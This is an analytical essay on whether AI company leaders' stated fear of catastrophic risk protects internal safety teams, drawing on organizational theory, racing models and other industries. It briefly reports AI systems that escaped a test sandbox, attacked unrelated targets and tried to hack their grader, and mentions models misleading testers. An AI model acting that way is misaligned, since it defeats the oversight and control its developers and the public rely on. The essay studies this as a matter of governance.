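# Does Leaders' Belief in Catastrophic AI Risk Protect Safety Teams?

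## Two kinds of internal team and what a leader's belief could change

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often employ staff to look for harm in what the rest of the company makes. Most of these staff work on one of two kinds of team. An *ethics team*, which many companies call a responsible-AI team, deals mainly with harms that AI causes now, such as bias, loss of privacy and unfair treatment. A *safety team* deals mainly with severe or catastrophic risks from advanced models, through research, testing or review before release. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control, or harm of similar scale.

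Several large technology companies cut their ethics teams in the early 2020s. A common explanation is that the teams existed to protect the company's reputation, so executives could do without them when budgets tightened. Safety teams might fare better, because their leaders say they fear the risks the teams study. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) are *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Founders of all four have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it is not obvious that this has helped their safety staff.

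### What the teams do, and why companies have them

Suppose a product group wants to launch a tool that ranks job applicants. The ethics team asks what data the model learned from, runs it on test applications, and compares its error rates by sex, race and age. The team then recommends retraining the model, restricting the tool to certain uses, or dropping the feature. Between reviews, the staff write guidelines for engineers, answer questions from the company's lawyers, and publish research on how to measure bias.

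A safety team spends more time on the model itself than on any one product. After a new model is trained, staff test whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and whether it misleads its testers or works around its restrictions. Engineers build filters and monitoring to block the worst uses. Researchers work on longer-term problems, such as how to supervise a model that outperforms its supervisors at a task. Before launch, someone has to compile the results and tell the executives whether the model is fit for release.

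In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed what determines the size of the risk, and the list comes close to a job description for such a team. It covers the safeguards against misuse and how developers test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A safety team usually can't decide the last of these by itself.

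The two kinds of team can overlap. Either could reasonably handle fraud or cyberattacks, and a company can put both kinds of work under one executive.

Companies set up ethics teams for several reasons. Biased products bring bad press and lawsuits, large customers ask awkward questions before they buy, and researchers inside the company push for a team because they think the products need one. Saying that a team was "created for reputation" is therefore a judgment about motive, and some former ethics staff would dispute it. They could fairly reply that they joined to fix products and did fix some, and that a budget cut years later is weak evidence of why a manager approved the team.

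The same suspicion applies to safety teams. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Rivals, he says, then take much more interest in the practice. He presents this as a way to spread good behavior through the industry, and it may well be one. But it also means that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire, so a leader who did not believe in catastrophic AI risk would still have some reason to keep a safety team. This makes it hard to tell how much a leader's belief adds to what concern for reputation would have produced anyway.

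### What the leaders have said

The earliest relevant statement comes from a 2011 interview on AI risk with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London company that Google later bought. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates DeepMind's formation to the year before. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. When asked how likely badly built AI was to lead to human extinction, he put the odds of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also thought that abstract safety work would stay shaky until researchers had a more concrete understanding of what such a system would be. Someone who believes both that AI is this dangerous and that safety work needs this understanding has a reason to build AI and study its dangers in the same company.

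Elon Musk, who then ran Tesla and SpaceX, took an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on October 24, 2014, and guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). The remark people remember from the event is his warning that artificial intelligence is like "summoning the demon", as Kedmey's (2014) headline put it. Musk later co-founded OpenAI and, in 2023, started xAI.

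Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote two blog posts about machine intelligence in 2015, before OpenAI existed. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reposts both in full. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that it could wipe people out while pursuing some other goal that required resources they were using, with no more ill will than a person feels toward bacteria when washing their hands.

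In the second post, Altman wanted governments to watch the companies doing this work, fund safety research, and require safeguards past a certain point of progress. His examples included doing the development only on computers cut off from any network, and requiring a human to approve each step of a program that improves itself. He was not optimistic that such measures would stop anything beyond accidental errors. He thanked several people, "especially Dario" (Amodei), for reading drafts.

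A few months later Altman told a conference audience that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports the remark, along with Altman's view that the US president should commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research. The remark about AI ending the world may have been half a joke, but it fairly describes the position these founders ended up in, building businesses on the technology they feared.

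Musk and Altman gave these warnings before either had an AI company to promote, so marketing is a poor explanation for them. Amodei dates his own work on AI risk to 2016, well before Anthropic was founded in 2021. These early statements are decent evidence that the three men sincerely believed in the risk at the time. They are much weaker evidence of what any of them would give up for that belief, since they had very little to give up then.

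The best-known joint declaration is a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on May 30, 2023. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Legg, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu as signatories.

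Marian Croak, who ran Google's center for responsible AI, also signed, so at least one senior person on the ethics side was willing to endorse the catastrophic concern in public.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed the statement, and The New York Times made the same point about Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research. Musk is not among the fifty signatories whom the Center lists first, though he had signed a different open letter that March, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The one-sentence statement committed its signatories to nothing, so a chief executive could sign it and then move a safety team's computers to a product group without contradicting it.

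Since then Hassabis has moved from general warnings to a specific proposal. In October 2023 he said the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. By July 2026 he was calling for an American watchdog that industry would fund and the government would oversee (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass before they could be sold in the United States, and the watchdog could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted.

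### The September 2026 calls for a slowdown

Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development during 2026. In January, he warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) of serious risks but also against "doomerism", by which he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about them. He also called any substantial slowing of the technology untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. On September 12, days after a researcher at his company had quit in protest, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

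Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which models being tested broke out of their confined environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Amodei stressed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

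In his 2015 posts, Altman suggested keeping advanced development on computers with no network connection. Eleven years later, models at his own company got out through a network connection. His proposal was a rule for governments to impose on everybody, not a promise about what OpenAI would do alone. Even so, when a leader recommends a safeguard for the industry, the leader's own staff may not be able to insist on it.

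Amodei's plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
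- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make a model safe and outsiders confirm they have done so, not that training halts. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes that even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

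Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei within a day. Musk posted, "Dario is right" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). In his reply, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already signed a petition asking the US government to help set a deliberate pace. President Trump was less enthusiastic, and told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. Later that month, though, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

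In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine but still thought the industry should not police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and wrote that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". If Karpf is right, sincerity matters less than most people arguing about these founders assume, and a safety team will fare about as well under a worried chief executive as under an indifferent one with the same investors.

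### Standing, and how to test for protection

To check this against events, "protection" has to mean something observable. A team's *standing* is its position in its company, judged by six things.

| Part of standing | A concrete sign of it |
|---|---|
| Mandate | A written charter lists the models that the team must review, and the list survives a reorganization |
| Reporting line | The team's head answers to the chief executive or the board, not to the executive whose product is under review |
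| Resources | The team receives the staff and computing power that the company promised |
| Power over releases | The team can hold a release, and the hold stands when a product executive objects |
| Job security | In a round of cuts, the team loses no larger a share of its people than the engineering groups lose |
| Freedom to speak | Staff can publish an unwelcome result, or describe it to an outside evaluator, and keep their jobs |

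A team can have some of these without the rest. It can be generously funded but have no say over releases, or be led by a well-placed executive but have no time to run its tests. Computing power counts as a resource because safety research on large models needs the same scarce chips that the company uses to train and sell them.

If leaders' belief protects safety teams, then when safety conflicts with revenue or speed, teams under leaders who fear a catastrophe should keep more of these six things than comparable teams under leaders who don't. Those conflicts matter most because a believer and a cynic will both keep a safety team that costs little and delays nothing. An observer who sees only years of quiet growth can therefore learn almost nothing about which kind of leader is in charge. Amodei has said that Anthropic tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit", which is a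 claim about such conflicts.

There are two obvious ways to run the comparison, and both have problems. One is to compare safety teams across developers, but nearly every leading Western developer has a founder on record as worried, which leaves Meta as the main contrast and a very small sample. The other is to compare safety teams with ethics teams, ideally inside one company, so that both have the same investors and chief executive. A leader who fears extinction has a direct reason to protect the safety team and much less reason to protect the ethics team. But an ethics review may delay one feature, while a safety review can delay the model on which the whole business depends. A safety team could therefore have more protection than an ethics team and still lose more disputes, because its requests can delay more of the business.

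## Why belief might protect a safety team, and why it might not

A chief executive's fear of catastrophe helps a safety team only if it changes what the executive does, such as funding the team through a bad year or delaying a launch when the team asks. Sociologists and management scholars have long studied when leaders' convictions affect an organization's daily work. More recently, economists have modeled developers who all fear the same disaster and race anyway. These researchers reach different conclusions, mostly for identifiable reasons, several of which have little to do with how strongly leaders hold their beliefs.

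### From an executive's beliefs to a company's choices

The argument that leaders' belief might protect a safety team rests on upper echelons theory. Hambrick and Mason (1984) proposed in *Upper Echelons* that the backgrounds of a company's top managers partly predict its strategic choices and performance. As *Upper echelons theory* (2007) restates the reasoning, executives' experiences, values and personalities greatly influence how they interpret the situations they face, and that interpretation affects what they choose.

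AI safety results leave a lot of room for interpretation. If testers find that a new model sometimes conceals its mistakes, this might be an artifact of the test or an early sign of something much worse. An executive who has worried about loss of control for fifteen years will probably want to know more before launch, while one who regards the subject as science fiction will probably want to patch the model quickly and launch it. An executive's outlook matters less after a failed brake test, because engineers mostly agree on what that result means. If upper echelons theory holds for AI developers, safety teams under worried leaders should find it easier to get money, meetings and the benefit of the doubt.

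Hambrick and Mason used observable backgrounds because beliefs are hard to measure. *How influential is experience* describes an objection from researchers who study managers' thinking. They agree that beliefs influence decisions but deny that a career history can serve as a proxy for beliefs. The AI founders have at least stated their beliefs publicly, though these statements are also only proxies.

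Leaders also differ in how much freedom they have to choose, which later work on the theory calls managerial discretion. A founder with controlling votes and spare cash can act on a fear of catastrophe, while one who has to raise billions of dollars for the next batch of chips may have the same fear but far fewer options. The theory also doesn't predict which choice that fear will lead to. A leader could conclude that the company should slow down, or that it should build powerful AI before somebody careless does.

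### Departments kept for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave a less hopeful account in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Researchers had repeatedly found large gaps between organizations' formal structures and their daily work, and Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why anyone would build structures that people didn't follow.

Their answer was legitimacy. Laws, professions and public opinion treat certain departments and procedures as marks of a well-run organization. Adopting them attracts support and guards against accusations of negligence, whether or not they improve the work. Their examples included no-smoking signs, which a company needs "regardless of their enforcement", and safety departments.

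Eventually the structure gets in the way of something the organization wants to do. Managers could abolish it or admit that it is for show, but either way they would lose the legitimacy it provides. They could promise reform, but that would concede that the present arrangement doesn't work. Meyer and Rowan expected such organizations to turn to *decoupling*, keeping the formal structure for show while making the real decisions without it. Typical signs are vague goals, work that managers delegate to professionals and don't supervise, and missing data on results. Their example is hospitals, which "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore their cure rates.

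They thought this most likely where outsiders can't easily judge the output. Nobody can easily tell whether a safety team has reduced the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so frontier developers look like good candidates for decoupling. A decoupled safety team might seem healthy. It would have a respected head, publish research, appear in every launch announcement, and survive budget cuts because closing it would embarrass the company. But executives would set launch dates without consulting it. Of the six parts of standing, such a team would do well on mandate and perhaps job security, but badly on power over releases.

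Decoupling doesn't require a cynical leader, though people who use the theory to accuse a company of hypocrisy tend to miss this. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff and managers sincerely assume everyone else is doing their job properly, and they called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". A chief executive who sincerely fears catastrophe can look at a well-staffed safety team, conclude that the risk is being handled, and stop checking.

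Sincere fear could also work against decoupling, which depends on nobody looking closely. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organizations to minimize inspection, and the outsiders who fund or accredit them to go along. A leader who badly wants to know whether the safety work functions has a reason to invite inspection. Amodei has offered outside evaluators employee-like access, which a decoupled company should be reluctant to do. The offer isn't decisive evidence, because Meyer and Rowan also expected inspection to turn into ceremony. Evaluators would learn much more from comparing the team's advice with the launch decisions than from reading the safety policy.

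Their paper makes an argument and offers propositions for others to test, and many of its examples are schools and hospitals. They put companies whose customers can inspect the product at the other end of the range, where survival often depends on efficiency. An AI developer has features of both, because customers can check whether a model writes good code but can't check the safety team's work.

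### The right to decide and actual influence

A safety team that takes part in real decisions may still be overruled. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, actual influence over what is decided. Someone without the formal right can have a great deal of real authority.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects. Neither knows at first which are good, and each puts effort into finding out. If the superior learns the answer, she picks her own favorite, whatever the subordinate proposed. If only the subordinate learns it, she approves his proposal, since picking blindly could be worse. Let E be the chance that she becomes informed and e the chance that he does. He then gets his way with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 20% and e is 80%, that is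 64%. If E rises to 70% and e stays the same, it drops to 24%. In practice it drops further, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding out.

Now make the superior a chief executive, the subordinate the head of the safety team, and the decision whether to release a model. A believing executive wants more or less what the safety head wants, so she has less reason to second-guess the recommendation. But she also has more at stake, and that pushes the other way. Aghion and Tirole's superior keeps investigating until the marginal cost of her effort equals

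(1 − αe)B

where B is the value to her of her preferred project and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's preferred project. Hold e at 0.8. If belief raises α from 0.5 to 0.9, the bracket falls from 0.60 to 0.28, and she checks much less. If belief also doubles B, the product is back up to 0.56 of the original stake, and she checks almost as hard as before.

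Considering only participation and not effort, Aghion and Tirole concluded that a superior should delegate the decisions that matter relatively little to her. By that reasoning, a chief executive who thinks a release could affect human survival would be very unlikely to let someone else decide on it. An indifferent executive might well let the safety team decide, at least until its decisions became expensive. A founder who is also an AI researcher can read the test results without help, which further weakens the team's real authority.

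Overwork and urgency have the opposite effect in the model. A superior with too many subordinates, or too little time before a product becomes obsolete, approves more proposals without looking into them. This may not help safety teams at companies that are always close to a launch, because the model has only one subordinate making a proposal on each decision. A chief executive deciding on a release also hears from the head of product. If she has no time to check either recommendation, the one that keeps the launch date will probably win.

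Safety staff who doubt their leaders might also raise concerns late. A subordinate whose aims differ from his boss's may be better off keeping early information to himself, because a better-informed boss can overrule him more often. A leader whose beliefs safety staff trust should hear about problems sooner, which helps even if she makes every decision herself.

The surest protection in this framework is a formal right that the superior can't override. Aghion and Tirole also described a compromise, *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can reverse the decision only with great difficulty. Their political example is a president whom legislators can remove only by impeachment. A comparable rule at an AI company would let the safety team hold a release and require the chief executive to go to the board to lift the hold. This rule would still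 protect the team if the chief executive stopped worrying about the risk, whereas trust might not.

### Racing a rival one trusts less

Most frontier developers have competitors, and some leaders say they fear what those competitors would build. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

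*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

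A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for *enmity* (a different e from Aghion and Tirole's). A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

Take n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team shaves a small amount ε off its safety, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the range over which capabilities vary. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at

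s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that expression exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle on s = 0.5, a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, an 80% chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears. Information makes things worse in this setting: two teams at full enmity that each learn their own capability, or everyone's, face a risk of about 67%.

The teams in this model all understand the danger exactly and consider no outcome worse than disaster, but they still cut safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also argues, without equations, that competing teams might move resources away from safety to win, even if they know how hard these systems are to control.

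In the model, belief can affect safety through enmity, which measures how bad a leader considers a rival's success relative to a disaster. If a leader comes to dread disaster more but feels the same about rivals, enmity falls and the leader chooses more safety. But if the leader also comes to dread a rival's success more, their choice of safety may not change.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows this for a single decision. A chief executive wants only to minimize the chance of catastrophe. She puts it at 10% if her company leads and 20% if a rival does. Her safety team proposes a pause that would cut the company's own risk to 5%, but would let the rival take the lead with probability d. The chance of catastrophe after a pause is then

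20d + 5(1 − d) = 5 + 15d percent

which is below 10% only if d is below one third. If she thinks the rival has a 40% chance of overtaking during the pause, she should turn the safety team down, even though she shares its goal completely.

If she becomes twice as frightened, and puts the risks at 20%, 40% and 10%, then pausing carries a risk of (10 + 30d)%, against 20% for carrying on. The threshold is still one third. In general, she should pause if d is less than (a − p)/(r − p), where a is the company's risk without a pause, p is its risk after one, and r is the rival's risk. Multiplying all three risks by the same number doesn't change this threshold.

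| What the leader believes | Own risk, no pause | Own risk after pause | Rival's risk | Pause if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| Everything is twice as dangerous | 20% | 10% | 40% | 33% |
| The rival is reckless | 10% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| The rival is no worse than her own company | 10% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| The pause is more effective | 10% | 2% | 20% | 44% |
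| The rival can use what the pause teaches | 10% | 5% | 14% | 56% |

Stronger fear does help against the profit motive. Suppose that losing the lead would also cost the company money, and that the executive considers that loss as bad as 10 extra percentage points of catastrophe risk. In the starting case, she should then pause only if d is below 20%. Doubling the three risks raises that threshold to 25%, and multiplying them further brings it closer to one third, but never past it. So a leader's greater fear helps a safety team when the argument against pausing is lost profit, but not when it is that a rival is more dangerous.

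The table also suggests why a safety team could often lose this argument. Its expertise covers the company's own risk, with and without a pause. But the decision depends just as much on how dangerous the rival is and how likely it is to overtake, and the safety team may know no more about those questions than the head of strategy does. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it would then lack the informational advantage that real authority depends on. Founders can also easily believe that their competitors are the reckless ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar worry about governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

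### Whether shared fear slows a race

The example treats d and the rival's risk as fixed, but both depend partly on what the company does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this objection to the view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a leader who refuses to pause because a rival won't has probably contributed to the rival's refusal.

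Economists disagree about whether a larger shared danger would restrain anyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found that it would not. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy a powerful system, and a catastrophe would harm both equally. That harm appears on both sides of the comparison between deploying and waiting, so it cancels out. Tan even found that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. But the model assumes that waiting protects nobody, because the other player will deploy anyway. This is like setting d close to 1 in the example above, which makes pausing an obviously bad idea.

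Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, got nearly the opposite result by modeling two firms that watch and respond to each other. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. Both firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end. They compared a strategy of always racing with one of pausing when capability gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not. In a middle range, either can persist. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer stable but the pausing strategy is.

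Each firm in this model can risk pausing because it can restart as soon as it sees the other move. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their newest capabilities for a while, restraint became harder to sustain, since a firm could build a larger lead before its rival noticed. Tan discusses another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint also becomes stable once the danger exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the players in that model choose before the race has started.

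Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to the present situation than Tan's in that AI developers can stop and start again many times, but further from it in that developers do keep capable models to themselves for months. So a leader's fear protects a safety team more when rivals share it and can verify each other's restraint. A leader who fears catastrophe alone, or can't tell what the others are doing, is in much the same position as the executive in the worked example.

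The example also leaves out time. A pause there lowers one company's risk once, but what researchers learn during a pause can make every later model safer. Gan (2026) models this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each puts into research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

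Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, and they are not estimates of the real risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan also ran the model with 25% in its place. The comparisons are more useful than the levels. The companies start out giving 5% of their computing power to safety. If a rule made every company give 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. A leader could give the safety team five times as much computing power and still leave most of the danger in place, because the danger comes mainly from the pace of AI development. Gan also found that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

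All of this assumes that people calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or choose Unsafe, move one and a half steps, and earn more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised that player's chance of a setback, which could occur only if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

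Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor players' general attitude to risk significantly affected how often they chose Unsafe. But in the fullest statistical models, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to take risks than players who were ahead.

These findings may not apply directly to chief executives. The setback hit one player, not the whole world, and Fernández Domingos and Han found the effects of opponents and race position in exploratory analyses, after the data did not support their main hypotheses. Still, the participants knew exactly how large the danger was, which no AI developer does, and they paid more attention to the other player than to the danger.

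### Evidence from other industries

Other industries have had worried executives and internal watchdogs for much longer. The studies below are much larger than any study of the handful of AI developers could be, but only some come fairly close to measuring what leaders believe. Others measure the formal power of the people who check for risk.

Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance*, tested the decoupling theory on corporate ethics programs. They surveyed roughly 250 Fortune 1000 companies. They predicted that outside pressure would produce practices that are easy to separate from daily work, such as a written code of conduct, while executives' own commitment to ethics would produce practices that are part of daily work, such as appraisals that affect managers' pay. The results generally supported this prediction.

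This is probably the best evidence for the optimistic view, since it links what executives care about to whether a program has any substance. But company officers rated their own executives' commitment, and people who run a serious program may well infer that their bosses are serious. The survey also covered a single point in time and asked about the programs' features, so it can't show whether commitment came first or whether a program would survive a dispute over a valuable product.

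Workplace safety researchers can measure outcomes by counting injuries. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne, Bergman and Arthur combined many earlier studies of how workers' views of safety at their company, known as its safety climate, relate to injuries. Of the views they examined, workers' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries. But the correlations were modest, and cause and effect seem to run both ways. Past injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. When colleagues keep getting hurt, workers may conclude that management doesn't care about safety.

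Perceived commitment also differs from belief. Workers can't see what an executive thinks, so they judge commitment by what happens when a production target conflicts with a safety rule. The result could equally well mean that conduct protects people and private conviction adds nothing. Factories also have enough minor accidents for managers to learn whether their precautions work, while developers worried about losing control of an AI may get only a few near misses, or none.

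Banks offer a closer comparison, because their risk managers also warn about rare and very large losses from activities that make money in the meantime. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at about seventy large American bank holding companies. They based it on facts such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met, rather than on asking people what they believed.

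Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. But directors who dislike risk may appoint a powerful risk officer and might avoid dangerous loans even without one, so the index could partly reflect their caution. Using earlier scores to predict later losses reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

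On balance, the banking study is more relevant to a safety team than the other two. It measures the kind of power the team would need, and it includes a period when caution had been expensive for years before it paid off. Nobody has measured belief and formal power in the same companies to see which matters when a company has one without the other. The most informative comparison would be between a company with a believing chief executive and a weak safety team, and one with a skeptical chief executive who can't easily override a strong team.

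### Could the warnings be marketing?

Some critics would reject the premise that the leaders believe what they say about catastrophic risk. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extremely powerful, which could impress investors and recruits. It could also persuade governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* sets the developers' public-spirited statements beside their incentive, as private companies, to beat competitors and gain market share.

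The usual reply is that some of the warnings came before there was any product to promote. This holds for the early statements by Musk and Altman. It is a little weaker for Legg, whose company already existed in 2011 and who presumably wanted to hire people and raise money, though predicting human extinction was unlikely to attract most investors at the time. The reply doesn't cover statements from 2023 onward, when the companies had products to promote. Someone who sincerely held a view in 2015 may now repeat it for commercial reasons, or may still believe it and also find it useful commercially. Founders with billions of dollars in shares may not know which is true of them.

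Another problem with the marketing theory is that warnings of catastrophe invite regulation, give plaintiffs' lawyers something to quote, and worry customers who only want help with everyday work. The theory is most plausible for audiences who like the idea of immense power, such as investors and ambitious engineers.

Leaders' talk of catastrophic risk could help safety teams even if the critics were entirely right. Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that a company which has built its reputation on caution will find it awkward to close the department that stands for it. Staff can also quote the chief executive's own speeches when they ask for computing power or object to a launch. An insincere leader would grant the requests that barely affect the business and refuse those that would hurt it, but a sincere leader who mainly feared a rival might do the same. An outsider who sees a safety team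 lose a dispute over a launch therefore can't conclude that the leader was lying about the risk.

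## What happened to corporate AI ethics teams

Ethics teams are the closest thing to a baseline for judging how safety teams have fared. Executives at large technology companies usually said they supported responsible AI, but few described biased software as a threat to human survival. Their teams therefore give some idea of how an internal watchdog fares when leaders support it out of goodwill and concern for reputation rather than fear of catastrophe. Journalists have covered several closures at famous companies, and researchers' interviews with staff, mostly anonymous, suggest that many teams were weak long before they closed.

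### What ethics staff said about their leaders

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, the earliest of four useful interview studies, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked practitioners how their companies organized responsible AI work and what would make it easier. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) asked what got in the way of that work. In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) looked for committees that review algorithms before an organization uses them. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked what had persuaded companies to take responsible AI more seriously.

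| Study | Interviews | When | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, at 19 organizations | Late 2019 | People working on responsible AI in product, policy, legal and other roles, 21 of them in the United States |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Around 2022 | Mainly current and former ethics staff at technology companies, plus four machine-learning workers outside ethics |
| Hadley and colleagues | 17 | July to September 2023 | Technical staff at companies, government bodies, nonprofits and universities |
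| Wang and colleagues | 16, at 13 companies | July to September 2023 | Ten scientists or engineers, two product staff, four managers or executives |

In 2019, companies often gave AI ethics work little formal standing. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did it on top of their official role, and 14 worked on it alone. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. Practitioners said their employers mostly acted when the press or a regulator forced them to, and several said their leaders saw reputational risk as the strongest reason for the work. Some deliberately appealed to this concern by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out about a system. This supports the view that companies set up ethics teams to protect their reputation,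 though it also shows that staff used that motive for their own purposes.

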